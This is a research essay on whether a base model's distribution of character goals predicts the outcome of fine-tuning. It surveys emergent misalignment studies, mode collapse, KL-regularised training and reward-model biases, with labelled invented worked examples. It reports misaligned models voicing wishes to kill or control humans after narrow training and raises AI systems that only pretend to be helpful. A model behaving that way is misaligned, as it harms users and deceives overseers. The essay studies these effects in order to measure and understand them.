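In *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, Giordani (2025) argues that narrow training merely wears away earlier alignment training. He compared three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the assistant, and an assistant trained on insecure code. He measured the probability each version gave to a reply in which an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The base and insecure versions gave it similar probabilities, and the original assistant gave it a much lower one. After "I wish I could", the original assistant strongly favoured words such as "help", while the other two spread their probability over a wider range of words, including "control" and "erase".

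On this view, bad behaviour was already in the base model and post-training had suppressed it. Training doesn't need to select a villainous character, but the base model's distribution still matters. If this explanation is right, a misaligned model should behave much like its base model, which is only partly true. Across three sets of questions, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found average correlations of about 0.3 between how harmless the pretrained model was on each question and how harmless the misaligned models were, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation between questions. Erosion also doesn't easily explain why the security-course control does much less damage with the same answers. Giordani shows that the two framings push the network's parameters in different and sometimes opposite directions, but this doesn't explain why the framing matters.

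Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, explain the spread by similarity to the training data. Before any narrow training, they recorded an assistant's internal activity on 822 user prompts and measured how far each prompt was from the average training prompt. After training, prompts closer to that average tended to draw more malicious answers. The correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This somewhat overstates the relationship because they reported only the best-performing layer for each model, but the pattern appeared in many layers.

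They also changed the format of the training data, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code with the same content. Switching from advice to code, or from code to advice, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. When they only prompted a model to act as an evil character, distance from the training data made no difference. This is good evidence against the idea that narrow training replaces the Assistant with a single villain who appears in every context.

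It is weaker evidence against a prior over characters. A network might form one set of hypotheses about an Assistant that writes code and another about an Assistant that gives advice, and training might mostly update the set relevant to the data. But anyone who defends the character account this way has to say in advance where one set ends and the next begins, or the account will fit any result. Li and colleagues' distance measure also has a limitation. It predicts where a model's behaviour will change, but doesn't explain why insecure code should lead to malice when the same code in a security lesson mostly doesn't.

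Another explanation is that the broad solution is easier to learn. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that general misalignment was more efficient and stable than misalignment confined to one subject. An efficient solution fits the training data with a small change to the network, and a stable one survives small disturbances. "Give harmful advice" is a simpler rule than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else", so the narrow rule may take more changes to the network. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried several learning schedules on risky financial advice to find a narrower solution, but none produced a clearly better-behaved model that had learned the task just as well.

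This and the character explanation could both be true. If pretraining text describes many people who are generally unscrupulous and few who are unscrupulous only about money, the network will already have a simple way to represent the first kind of person. How easily the network learns a goal would then depend partly on the prior, but also on the network's architecture and training settings, which have nothing to do with how often such people appear. A researcher who measures only how fast a goal takes over can't tell these influences apart.

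Some of the apparent generalisation may come from accidents in the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With lengths matched, the model went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues had reported that 35 training steps on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1% in a model trained on insecure code. Researchers should check whether length differences explain such a fast recovery before treating its speed as a measure of the prior.

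A low score after such a cure can also be misleading. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Its misalignment on the standard questions fell to about 0.1%, but bad answers sometimes returned when the prompt resembled the original coding data. The feedback test should therefore include some new situations that are close to the training examples and some that are far from them.

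### Does changing the prior change the result?

If emergent misalignment selects characters from a prior, changing the prior should change the outcome. Tice and colleagues tested this with models they had trained on different amounts of text about good and bad AIs. They trained each of the four post-trained models on three narrow harmful datasets. Every model became misaligned on every dataset, including the one trained on extra documents about well-behaved AIs, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others.

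This counts against a simple version of the theory, but less than it seems, because strong evidence can overwhelm very different priors. Suppose, as an invented example, that one network gives a malicious Assistant a prior of 10% and another gives it 1%, and that a malicious Assistant is twice as likely as a benign one to produce each training example. After 20 examples, both networks assign a malicious Assistant a probability above 99.9%. The second network needs only three or four more examples than the first to reach the same probability, so a test at the end of training would miss the difference.

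The difference should be easier to see early in training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that models usually learned the narrow task before they became misaligned, and that stopping early avoided most of the misalignment while keeping over 90% of the task performance. If the examples were simply evidence about a character, much of the change should come while the model is still learning to predict them. But Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature grew more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although it took at least 25% to produce misaligned answers. The character may therefore begin to change before the model's answers to the test questions do.

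*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the prior more directly, using simple artificial tasks that each had a normal and a "misaligned" version. The misaligned version's share of pretraining ranged from 32.5% to 100%, and the models then received eight steps of narrow training. On an easy task, the share had little effect on how far the misaligned behaviour spread. On a hard task, the ratio of this spread to the change in the trained task rose from about 0.20 to 0.37 as the share increased. This suggests that earlier exposure matters most when the behaviour is difficult to learn from scratch, though these tasks are far simpler than writing a character with a goal.

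A feedback test on a base model should record the share of each goal at many points during training, starting with the first few steps. It should also use several training runs, since one goal may take over faster than another by chance. If two goals start with equal shares but one consistently takes over sooner under the same reward, something other than their starting shares must cause the difference.

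## How mode collapse distorts the estimate

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few likely answers, so that their frequencies no longer reflect the earlier distribution. Suppose a researcher rewards every story in which Ines keeps her eleven employees, then finds that 99% of the trained model's stories show her caring for others. With the invented prior of 60% care for others, 30% self-advancement and 10% power over others, ideal training on that reward gave care a share of only 75%. The other 24 points would come from mode collapse, so the researcher would be wrong to conclude that the base model's characters almost never keep their staff for any other reason.

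Training should sometimes narrow the distribution. If a base model puts the chance that a statement is true at 80%, it might answer a question about it with "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, while developers want an assistant that answers "probably" every time. And if a reward favours care, care should become more common. Narrowing distorts a measurement of the prior over goals when training changes the ratio between stories that earned the same reward, because ideal training with a KL penalty preserves that ratio.

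### The model that kept picking 97

In 2022 janus, who had popularized the comparison of base models to simulators, described odd patterns in the output of text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. When asked for a random number from 0 to 100, the model strongly favoured 97. An older base model, davinci, gave the numbers fairly even probabilities, with 42 slightly more likely. In text-davinci-002's comic stories about a lawyer hired by a chatbot, the lawyer walked out in story after story. Even when janus rewrote sentences in the middle of its answer about whether bugs are real, the answer often still ended by leaving the question up to each individual.

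Raising the temperature didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers hardly changed, and at 1.9 they became nonsense. So training had probably done more than sharpen the base model's preferences. The answer 97 is further evidence of this, since sharpening would have favoured 42.

janus called this mode collapse, a term researchers already used for image generators that produce only a few kinds of picture. The post blamed RLHF, and many readers assumed the same, until janus learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model. OpenAI had fine-tuned it on replies written by people and on outputs from earlier models that raters had scored 7 out of 7. Some of those earlier models may have gone through RLHF, which could therefore still have contributed indirectly.

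In a later post on the same forum, researchers tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF. The model did not pick 97 unusually often, and on one prompt the base model's numbers were the least varied. The researchers knew of no strong argument that RLHF should cause more collapse than other fine-tuning, and pointed out that its KL penalty should limit collapse.

They had measured the spread of probability over the next token, though, and a commenter objected that this can miss collapse in a story as a whole. OpenAI researchers had once overtrained a model to write positive text, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the opening. Such a model could still have as many likely options for each word as before. Studies of characters' goals should therefore measure how varied the goals are rather than how varied the tokens are.

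### Variety after each stage of training

Hamilton (2024) studied whole texts, sampling 4,374 stories from three OpenAI models, and found that successive versions of GPT-3 were less and less able to write from different authors' perspectives. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a workshop paper from the same year, measured variety in the next token and in complete outputs after each stage of controlled training for a series of models. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on sample replies, affected the two kinds of variety differently from fine-tuning on rewards. Both sides of the forum argument may therefore have been right about what they measured.

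*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning can leave a model's outputs either less varied or more varied than the texts it is supposed to match, depending on the model and the data. Preference training, by contrast, tends to reduce variety. A researcher who compares only the base model with the finished assistant could miss both effects if they cancel. In a hypothetical case, supervised fine-tuning raises the share of power-hungry characters from 10% to 15%, and preference training brings it back to 10%.

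Something similar happens when developers reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) cites several studies in which this training made a model more likely to be right on its first attempt but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. Sometimes the trained model did worse than its base model when both were given many attempts. It had become better at the solutions it used most and had nearly stopped trying others.

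### How rewards favour the leader

One cause lies in reward maximisation itself. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simplified learner that chooses among a few outcomes and adjusts a separate parameter for each. If pᵢ is the current probability of outcome i, and its advantage aᵢ is its reward minus the average reward, then

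rate of change of ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

The advantage has a larger effect when an outcome is already common, because the learner tries it more often. So if two outcomes are equally good and better than average, the one that starts out more common becomes even more common relative to the other.

Suppose the reward is 1 for care, 1 for self-advancement and 0 for power. The average reward is 0.9, so care and self-advancement both have an advantage of 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, which is positive, so care gains on self-advancement. Following the equation until power has fallen to 1% gives these shares:

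| | Care for others | Self-advancement | Power over others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Ideal training with a KL penalty | 66% | 33% | 1% |
| Reward alone | 79% | 20% | 1% |

Power fell by nine points in both trained models, as intended. Care remains twice as common as self-advancement in the model trained with the KL penalty, but becomes four times as common in the model trained on reward alone, even though both goals received the same reward.

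If every outcome earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the equation from Sinha and colleagues predicts no change, so they overstate their case when they write that the argument doesn't depend on unequal rewards. The shares of the highest-reward outcomes diverge only while some lower-reward outcome still has a share. A real network also uses the same parameters for many outcomes, so its shares won't follow this equation exactly.

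However, the tendency did appear in their experiments. In one experiment, a program moved around a grid with four equally rewarded regions. Two standard training methods put most of the probability on a single region, even with an added incentive for variety.

### When the KL penalty is weak

A KL penalty opposes this tendency, but if the penalty is very small, tiny differences in reward have enormous effects (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, 2025). Suppose a reward model scores caring stories 0.01 higher than the others because they contain fewer swear words. With a penalty weight b of 0.1, the odds of a caring story rise by about 10%. With b = 0.001, they rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a sample of practical size is unlikely to contain any other goal.

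They also use "mode collapse" more broadly than a study of priors should, since they apply it even when training keeps the base model's preference between equally rewarded answers. That preference is a defect for a developer who wants many different solutions, but a researcher needs it to recover the prior.

The difference matters because remedies for mode collapse can erase information about the prior. GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the reward of good but improbable answers until all good answers are equally likely. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by how often the outcome occurs, which makes the final shares proportional to the rewards. If care, self-advancement and power all earned the same reward, either method would push each towards a third of the answers, whatever the prior had been. That may be excellent for designing molecules, which both papers try, but a researcher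 who used either method in a feedback test would measure the method's effect instead of the prior.

If a yes-or-no reward checks only whether Ines keeps her crew, a model can earn the maximum by repeating one passing story. Ideal training with a weak KL penalty would still keep the passing stories in the same proportions to one another as in the base model. But a real network can usually only approximate that result, and Dymetman argues that a weak penalty then pushes it towards a few safe outputs.

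His toy example has five possible outputs, of which three pass. Among the passing ones, the base model's proportions are 20%, 44% and 36%. Compare two imperfect models:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outputs that pass | 93% | 98% |
| Proportions among those that pass | 20%, 44%, 36% | 5%, 5%, 90% |
| KL divergence from the base model | 0.44 | 1.22 |

The training objective is the pass rate minus b times the divergence. At b = 0.1, Model 1 scores 0.886 and Model 2 scores 0.858, so training should favor Model 1, which has the right proportions. Below b = 0.064 the order reverses, because Model 2's five-point advantage in pass rate outweighs the damage to its proportions. A researcher who weakens the penalty to get a clean result could therefore end up with a model that writes a single stock plot. Dymetman supports the argument with toy models, so the threshold for a large language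 model still has to be measured.

### Raters who like the familiar

Even with a sensible penalty and a perfect reward model, the feedback itself can narrow the outputs. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters prefer text that is familiar and easy to read, even when it is no better than the alternative. They represent this as an extra term in the reward:

r(y) = u(y) + α ln P₀(y)

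Here u(y) is the real usefulness of the reply y, P₀(y) is its probability under the base model, and α is the strength of the raters' taste for typical text. Putting this reward into the formula for ideal training gives

P*(y) ∝ P₀(y) e^(r(y)/b) = P₀(y)^(1 + α/b) e^(u(y)/b)

If several replies are equally useful, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on P₀ raised to the power k, where k = 1 + α/b. When α is above zero, k is above 1, and probability shifts from the less likely of these replies to the more likely ones, just as it would if the temperature were divided by k.

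Suppose raters respond in this way to the goals in our invented prior, with α = 0.2 and b = 0.1, so that k = 3. The cubes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are 0.216, 0.027 and 0.001. Dividing by their total, 0.244, gives 88.5% care, 11.1% self-advancement and 0.4% power. Training has reduced the share of characters who want power from one in ten to one in 244, even though no rater marked a character down for wanting it.

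If we know that k = 3, we can undo this by taking cube roots and rescaling. But if we wrongly assumed k = 2, we would estimate power at 4.8% instead of 10%.

There is fairly good evidence that raters prefer typical replies. *Verbalized Sampling* took 6,874 pairs of replies that people had judged equally correct, and compared their helpfulness ratings with their log-probabilities under two large base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero. Typical replies may also be clearer, and clarity is part of being helpful, so some of this preference may not be bias.

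These estimates don't justify a k as high as 3, because they use the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole reply. If raters respond to the average, then for a 200-token reply with b = 0.1 the exponent is 1 + 0.57/(200 × 0.1), or about 1.03. The bias can still matter. If one reply's average log-probability is 0.1 higher than another's, the bias multiplies its odds against the other by e^0.57, or about 1.8.

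Sharpening whole stories can also do something stranger than favouring the commonest goal. Suppose the base model writes 60 different caring stories, each with a probability of 1%, ten stories about self-advancement at 3% each, and one stock story about a tyrant at 10%. (These numbers are invented too.) The goals again have shares of 60, 30 and 10%. With k = 3:

| Goal | Sum of the cubes | Share after sharpening |
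| --- | --- | --- |
| Care for others | 60 × 0.01³ = 0.00006 | 5% |
| Self-advancement | 10 × 0.03³ = 0.00027 | 20% |
| Power over others | 1 × 0.10³ = 0.001 | 75% |

Power becomes the most common goal because the one story about it is the likeliest single text. So the goal a collapsed model produces most often may just be the one people write about most predictably, even if other goals were more common before training.

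### One collapsed run is one draw

Mode collapse can happen by chance, even when every goal earns the same reward. Suppose 60% of a model's stories have caring characters. A researcher draws 100 stories, trains the model to match the goals in that sample, and repeats the process. If the first sample happens to contain 64 caring stories, the next will vary around 64% instead of 60%. Each later sample can shift the share again, and nothing returns it to 60%. Once a goal is missing from a sample, it never returns, so eventually only one goal is left.

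Population geneticists call this the neutral Wright–Fisher model and use it for gene variants that spread or die out by chance. Each goal's chance of winning equals its starting share. On average, a goal's share doesn't change from one round to the next, so its average over many runs stays at its starting value. Each run ends with the goal's share at either 0 or 100%, so care, which starts at 60%, must win 60% of the runs. Likewise, self-advancement wins 30% and power 10%.

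One run in ten would therefore end with every character seeking power. A completely collapsed run contains only as much information about the prior as a single story from the base model, so a researcher who trained one model and got that run might wrongly report that nearly all of the base model's characters seek power. If 12 out of 20 runs end in care, the estimate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 39 to 78%. Reducing the margin of error to 5 points would take about 370 training runs.

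Stopping earlier helps a great deal. With 100 stories per round, this is how much care's share varies between runs:

| Rounds of training | Average share of care | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 5 points |
| 10 | 60% | 15 points |
| 100 | 60% | 39 points |
| Until one goal is left | 60% | 49 points |

The argument also needs the rewards to be exactly equal. Suppose that each round favours power stories by 2%, perhaps because of a slight bias in the reward model. Power's chance of taking over is then approximately

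(1 − e^(−2Nsp)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

where N is the number of stories per round, s the advantage and p the starting share. With N = 100, s = 0.02 and p = 0.1, the chance is 34% instead of 10%. With 1,000 stories per round it is 98%. Larger samples reduce the luck in each round, but they also give a small bias time to decide the outcome. At that point even a thousand runs would measure the reward model's bias and hardly reflect the prior.

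Real feedback training differs from this. Many methods subtract the average reward before each update, so the model wouldn't change if every story earned the same score, though reward models rarely give identical scores. The closest match is repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own approved outputs. OpenAI did something partly like one round of this when it trained text-davinci-002 on highly rated outputs from earlier models.

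### Lost, or packed into longer answers?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) doubt that alignment training loses much. They argue that an assistant's output seems less varied mostly because it leaves out irrelevant and unhelpful material, and because its longer replies combine information that a base model would have spread over several. By contrast, *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) reports that models trained with RLHF become worse at predicting the next token in ordinary documents, and that their replies to the same prompt tend to repeat the same stretches of text, which seem to act as an outline.

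The two accounts conflict less over goals than they do in general. An assistant asked what Ines might do with the ferry company may reply every time that she could reassure the staff, find a buyer or raise the fares. Ten such replies are nearly identical, yet each contains all three possibilities, so Lake and colleagues could fairly say that no information about the possibilities has been lost. But the list doesn't show that one possibility was six times as common as another. A prior over goals consists of those proportions, and a model can lose them while still listing every goal.

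### Checking a training run for collapse

The first thing to track is the entropy of the goals at each checkpoint:

H = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

Entropy H is easier to interpret as e^H, the number of equally common goals that would be just as varied. The invented prior has an entropy of 0.90, equivalent to 2.5 goals, and the sharpened version with 88.5% care has 0.37, equivalent to 1.5. A fall in entropy doesn't prove collapse, since a reward for care should reduce it anyway. A better test compares the measured entropy with what the formula for ideal training predicts at that reward and penalty.

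Researchers should calculate the entropy of characters' goals separately for each opening and then average, because pooling the openings can hide mode collapse. Suppose the trained model gives the character the same goal every time it continues a given opening, so that one of 40 openings always produces a kind Ines and another always produces an ambitious boxer. The pooled shares of the goals could still be 60, 30 and 10%. The baseline is the base model's entropy on the same openings, sampled at temperature 1 without truncating the distribution, and it may already be low for some openings.

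The researcher can repeat the run with different random seeds to see how much of the result is luck. If the shares differ between seeds by much more than sampling error, a single run is unreliable, however many stories the researcher samples from it. The earliest checkpoints with a measurable change are the most useful, because luck and small biases have had little time to build up. These checkpoints haven't reached the ideal solution either, so the researcher still needs a control such as the stories with rain.

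Varying the KL penalty is the most informative check, because it can expose sharpening without anyone having to know how strong the raters' taste is. If raters favour typical goals and training reaches its optimum, then for any two goals g and h

ln(P*(g) / P*(h)) = ln(P₀(g) / P₀(h)) + (1/b) × [u(g) − u(h) + α ln(P₀(g) / P₀(h))]

Everything in the square brackets stays the same when b changes. Plotted against 1/b, the left-hand side is therefore a straight line, and where the line meets 1/b = 0 it gives the log of the original ratio. With α = 0.2 and equal usefulness, the invented prior gives these values for care and power:

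| Penalty weight b | 1/b | Care stories per power story | Logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 14.7 | 2.69 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 36 | 3.58 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 216 | 5.38 |

The logarithm rises by 0.36 for each unit increase in 1/b. Extrapolating from 2.69 back to 1/b = 0 gives 1.79, the logarithm of 6, which is the original ratio of 60% to 10%. A researcher who had trained only at b = 0.1 would have estimated power at less than 0.5%.

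If the points don't lie on a line, training may have stopped early, the network may produce only a few safe stories, or the sharpening may act on whole stories, which bends the curve. Strong penalties are then the most useful because they leave the shortest distance to extrapolate. But they also make the trained model more like the base model, so it takes more stories to distinguish the estimate from noise.

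### What verbalized sampling restores

When a researcher has only a finished assistant and not the base model, *Verbalized Sampling* offers a way to recover some variety without any training. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. The idea is that a collapsed model gives the most typical answer to any request, so it gives one particular joke when asked for a joke but a varied set when asked for a distribution.

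The method did make the outputs of several well-known assistants more varied. On a scale where 0 means identical in meaning and 100 means completely different, the average scores were:

| Task | One answer per request | Several answers | Several with probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Well over half of the improvement in each row comes from asking for several answers, and the probabilities add less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no reliable benefit from the probabilities. For questions with many answers, it compared the method with asking for all the answers. When GPT-4o could give up to 100 answers, plain requests covered 93% and requests with probabilities covered 87%. With a small Llama model, the two were about equal.

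For creative writing, verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. That figure measures how much the outputs differ from one another, not how common each kind of output is. If we measure variety as the chance that two random stories have different goals, the invented prior scores 54%, but so does a model with 10% care, 30% self-advancement and 60% power. A method could therefore recover all of the variety by such a measure and still rank the goals in the wrong order by frequency.

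The stated probabilities don't solve this, because they are text that the assistant writes, and models often state percentages that don't match how they behave. When asked to name a US state, one assistant listed California at 0.25 and Alaska at 0.17. Users can also ask for answers with a probability below some threshold, and in tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lower threshold produced more varied outputs. This is useful for writing fiction, but it lets the researcher choose how varied the characters are, and the method doesn't show which threshold matches the prior.

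The best evidence that verbalized sampling can improve proportions comes from simulated conversations in which one speaker asks another to donate to charity. The simulated donations matched the pattern of real people's donations more closely with the method than without it, especially in larger models. GPT-4.1 did about as well as a small model trained on the real conversations. The researchers could check this because they had a record of what people gave. The corresponding record for a prior over goals is a set of stories from the base model, and a researcher who has those can count the goals directly.

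## Comparing prompting with feedback on the same model

Counting goals in sampled stories takes much less compute than training a model towards each goal. If the two methods gave the same results, researchers could mostly skip the training. Testing this would require running both methods on the same base model with the same list of goals. The closest existing studies compare different models or start from models already trained as assistants, so they only partly show whether the methods agree.

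### Does feedback only select?

Prompting and feedback should give similar results if what Hubinger and colleagues call the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is true. Under this hypothesis, a model trained on feedback is still a predictor, but it predicts from a selected part of the base model's distribution. Rewarding stories about power would then work like a prompt that asks for them, and the model would write more of the stories it already sometimes wrote. Alternatively, feedback might turn the predictor into something else, such as an agent that pursues reward.

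They find the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail. First, a base model needs some machinery for planning in order to predict people who plan. Training for helpfulness might keep that machinery, use it to choose the model's own outputs, and discard the rest of the character. Second, a prompt supplies the condition directly, whereas a trained model has to store it in its parameters. If the condition is complicated, an agent that has a simple goal and works out what raters want could be easier to store. Mixing pretraining text into the feedback training, or adding a KL penalty, should make the first failure less likely, because the model still has to predict everyone else.

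They also propose testing whether a prompt can make the base model do whatever the trained model does. Failing to find such a prompt proves little, because nobody can try every prompt. Success can also be too easy. For example, almost any base model given twenty stories about tyrants will write another. A "soft prompt", a list of numbers that a researcher tunes by training and feeds to the model in place of words, can hold so much information that using it is hardly different from training the model. A fair test would limit the prompt to a sentence or two and compare many completions, not just the best match.

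To study goals, a researcher can condition the base model literally, without a prompt, by sampling its stories and keeping only those about power. They can then compare these with the trained model's stories about power on features that nobody rewarded, such as length, setting and whether the character succeeds. If 70% of power-seeking characters fail in the base model's stories but only 20% fail in the trained model's (invented figures), training has done more than make stories about power more common.

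The KL divergence gives a second check. Keeping only the stories that make up a share s of a model's output shifts the distribution by exactly ln(1/s). If characters pursue power in 10% of the stories after every opening, ideal training that produces only such stories shifts the model by ln 10, or 2.3 nats. A measured divergence of 30 would mean that most of the change was unrelated to the goal.

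Even if the hypothesis is true, the reward may not determine which character training selects. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a reward for helpfulness fits both a very helpful AI and an AI pretending to be helpful. If both earn the same reward, their shares in the base model decide which is more common after training, so a prompting estimate would be most useful in this case.

### What reward models inherit

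Developers usually build a reward model from a language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the reward model keeps the language model's preferences. In an earlier study, several of the same researchers had two reward models score one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. The one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, and the one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

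The new study tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, with 54 prompts. It compared how they ranked words for agency, such as "success" and "skills", with words for communion, such as "friends" and "love". On prompts for the best thing, the Llama models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma models did. On prompts for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were about 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to medium.

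On average, the Llama models' ten top-scoring words still included more for communion (3.67) than for agency (2.33). The Gemma models had five for communion and none for agency. The two families also differ in size, since three of the four Gemma models have 27 billion parameters and no Llama model has more than 8 billion.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the language models themselves. They ranked 82 nouns by their log-probability after each prompt in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions (F(1, 208) = 58.3) and the pretrained ones (F(1, 208) = 43.2). F compares the variation that a pattern explains with the variation left over, so a value near 1 would be consistent with chance.

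These impressive numbers show that the split persists when the questions are reworded, but not that it would appear in answers to other questions or in stories. The 54 prompts are 27 wordings of "What is the best thing?" and 27 of "What is the worst thing?". Each prompt gives one median rank per model and type of word, which makes 216 medians, and subtracting one for each of the eight group averages leaves the 208 in the brackets. The calculation therefore treats near-identical questions as separate evidence.

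To find the words that most distinguish two models, Christian and colleagues ran the formula for ideal feedback training backwards. If one model gives a word probability p and another gives it q, a reward proportional to ln(q/p) would turn the first model into the second. But this ratio can be huge for words that neither model would ever use. Suppose a nonsense token goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion, while "Freedom" goes from 5% to 40%. The log-ratios are 6.9 and 2.1, so the nonsense ranks first. The mixture-weighted log-ratio corrects this by multiplying by the average of the two probabilities:

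score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

"Freedom" now scores 0.47 and the nonsense token about 0.000000003. The score was tested on a copy of Gemma trained to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience", to see whether it could find those words. It did as well as the best alternative, with the advantage that swapping the two models only reverses its sign.

Of the 85,517 tokens shared by the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families. The score is good for finding differences between models, but researchers can't convert it into the share of characters with a goal, because it combines how common a word is with how much the models disagree about it.

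The best evidence about feedback comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves, using the same settings and data for each starting model. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. More data reduced the final gap, and they estimate that removing most of it took about 100,000 preference pairs or more. A model built on Qwen2.5 3B favoured communion even more than Gemma's did, and it still differed from the others after 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from another team still differed after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team used a method designed to preserve the original model's abilities.

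These training results come from one prompt, which asks about the greatest thing ever, and from models with 2 or 3 billion parameters. Most of the evidence is about single words, although the earlier study found similar patterns in longer answers. The reward models also started from instruction-tuned checkpoints, so the only evidence linking the split to pretraining is the log-probabilities of one pair of pretrained models.

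The study compares models, not goals, so it doesn't show that the goals most common in one base model are the easiest to train. It does show that a test of this could be biased, because a reward model built from the same base model may share its preferences and score common goals higher. Suppose this adds 0.05 × ln P₀(g) to the reward for goal g, with a penalty weight of 0.1. Invented starting shares of 60% care for others, 30% self-advancement and 10% power over others would then become 70%, 25% and 5%, even if people liked all three goals equally. Prompting and feedback would seem to agree on the order of the goals, but they would not be independent measurements.

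### Which training stage sets values?

A study of politeness also found that the starting model matters. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, gave models short scenarios in which, for example, someone has baked a cake, a friend privately rates it from one to five stars, and the model chooses what the friend says. They fitted the choices with a formula that psychologists use for human speakers:

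P(remark) ∝ exp(α × (w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression))

Information is how well the remark conveys the real rating, kindness is how good it makes the baker feel, and impression is how well it shows the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. The weights w are how much the speaker cares about each of these, and α measures how consistently they choose the best remark.

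Murthy and colleagues tracked these weights in eight training runs, covering every combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two feedback datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. Data that emphasised harmlessness raised the weight on kindness, while data that emphasised instruction-following and truthfulness raised the weight on information. Qwen still gave more weight to information than Llama did throughout training. Murthy and colleagues conclude that the choice of starting model may matter more than the choice of feedback data or training method.

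In one contrary result, PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, moved the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker projects to about the same value in all four runs, perhaps because they shared a reward model. With DPO, which trains directly on pairs of better and worse replies, Qwen and Llama kept different balances.

Both starting models were already instruction-tuned, so this study can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of early post-training. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) started from base models. They fine-tuned them on sample replies, then trained them on preferences, and at regular intervals asked them 550 questions on eleven topics such as immigration and the death penalty. GPT-4o labelled each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed.

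The sample replies had a large and rapid effect. Training Llama 3 3B on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of training. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, raised the share of neutral answers by only 1 point and supportive ones by 15. The results differed because 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

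Bhatia and colleagues report that the preference training then caused "minimal to no" change. This slightly overstates their result, because in one set of runs support for action on climate change rose by 20 points with PPO and 27 with SimPO, a variant of DPO. But most changes were small. In the two standard datasets they used, the better and worse replies usually take much the same position and differ mainly in style, so training on them does little to change the model's values.

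To test this explanation, they wrote pairs of replies that took opposite sides and trained models to prefer one side. These are the changes for immigration in the Llama 3 3B model that had first trained on WildChat, in percentage points:

| Method | Learning rate | Support, when rewarded | Opposition, when rewarded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO | 0.0000005 | 0 | +8 |
| SimPO | 0.0000005 | +15 | +2 |
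| DPO | 0.00001 | +53 | +46 |

They attribute the differences to the methods. PPO's KL penalty probably does restrict the model, since weakening it allowed more change. But they also gave DPO a learning rate twenty times as high as the other two methods, so its larger effect may partly reflect larger updates.

They also claim that DPO amplifies positions the model already favours and shifts it only partway towards others. This is close to the question of whether a prior predicts the result of feedback. Their full results support the claim better for one model than for the other. Averaged over the eleven topics, rewarding support in Qwen3 4B raised support by 44 percentage points, while rewarding opposition raised opposition by 23. For Llama 3 3B, the figures were 42 and 49. Percentage points are a poor measure here because a position that starts at 70% can't rise by 40 points. Comparing changes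 in log-odds would be fairer.

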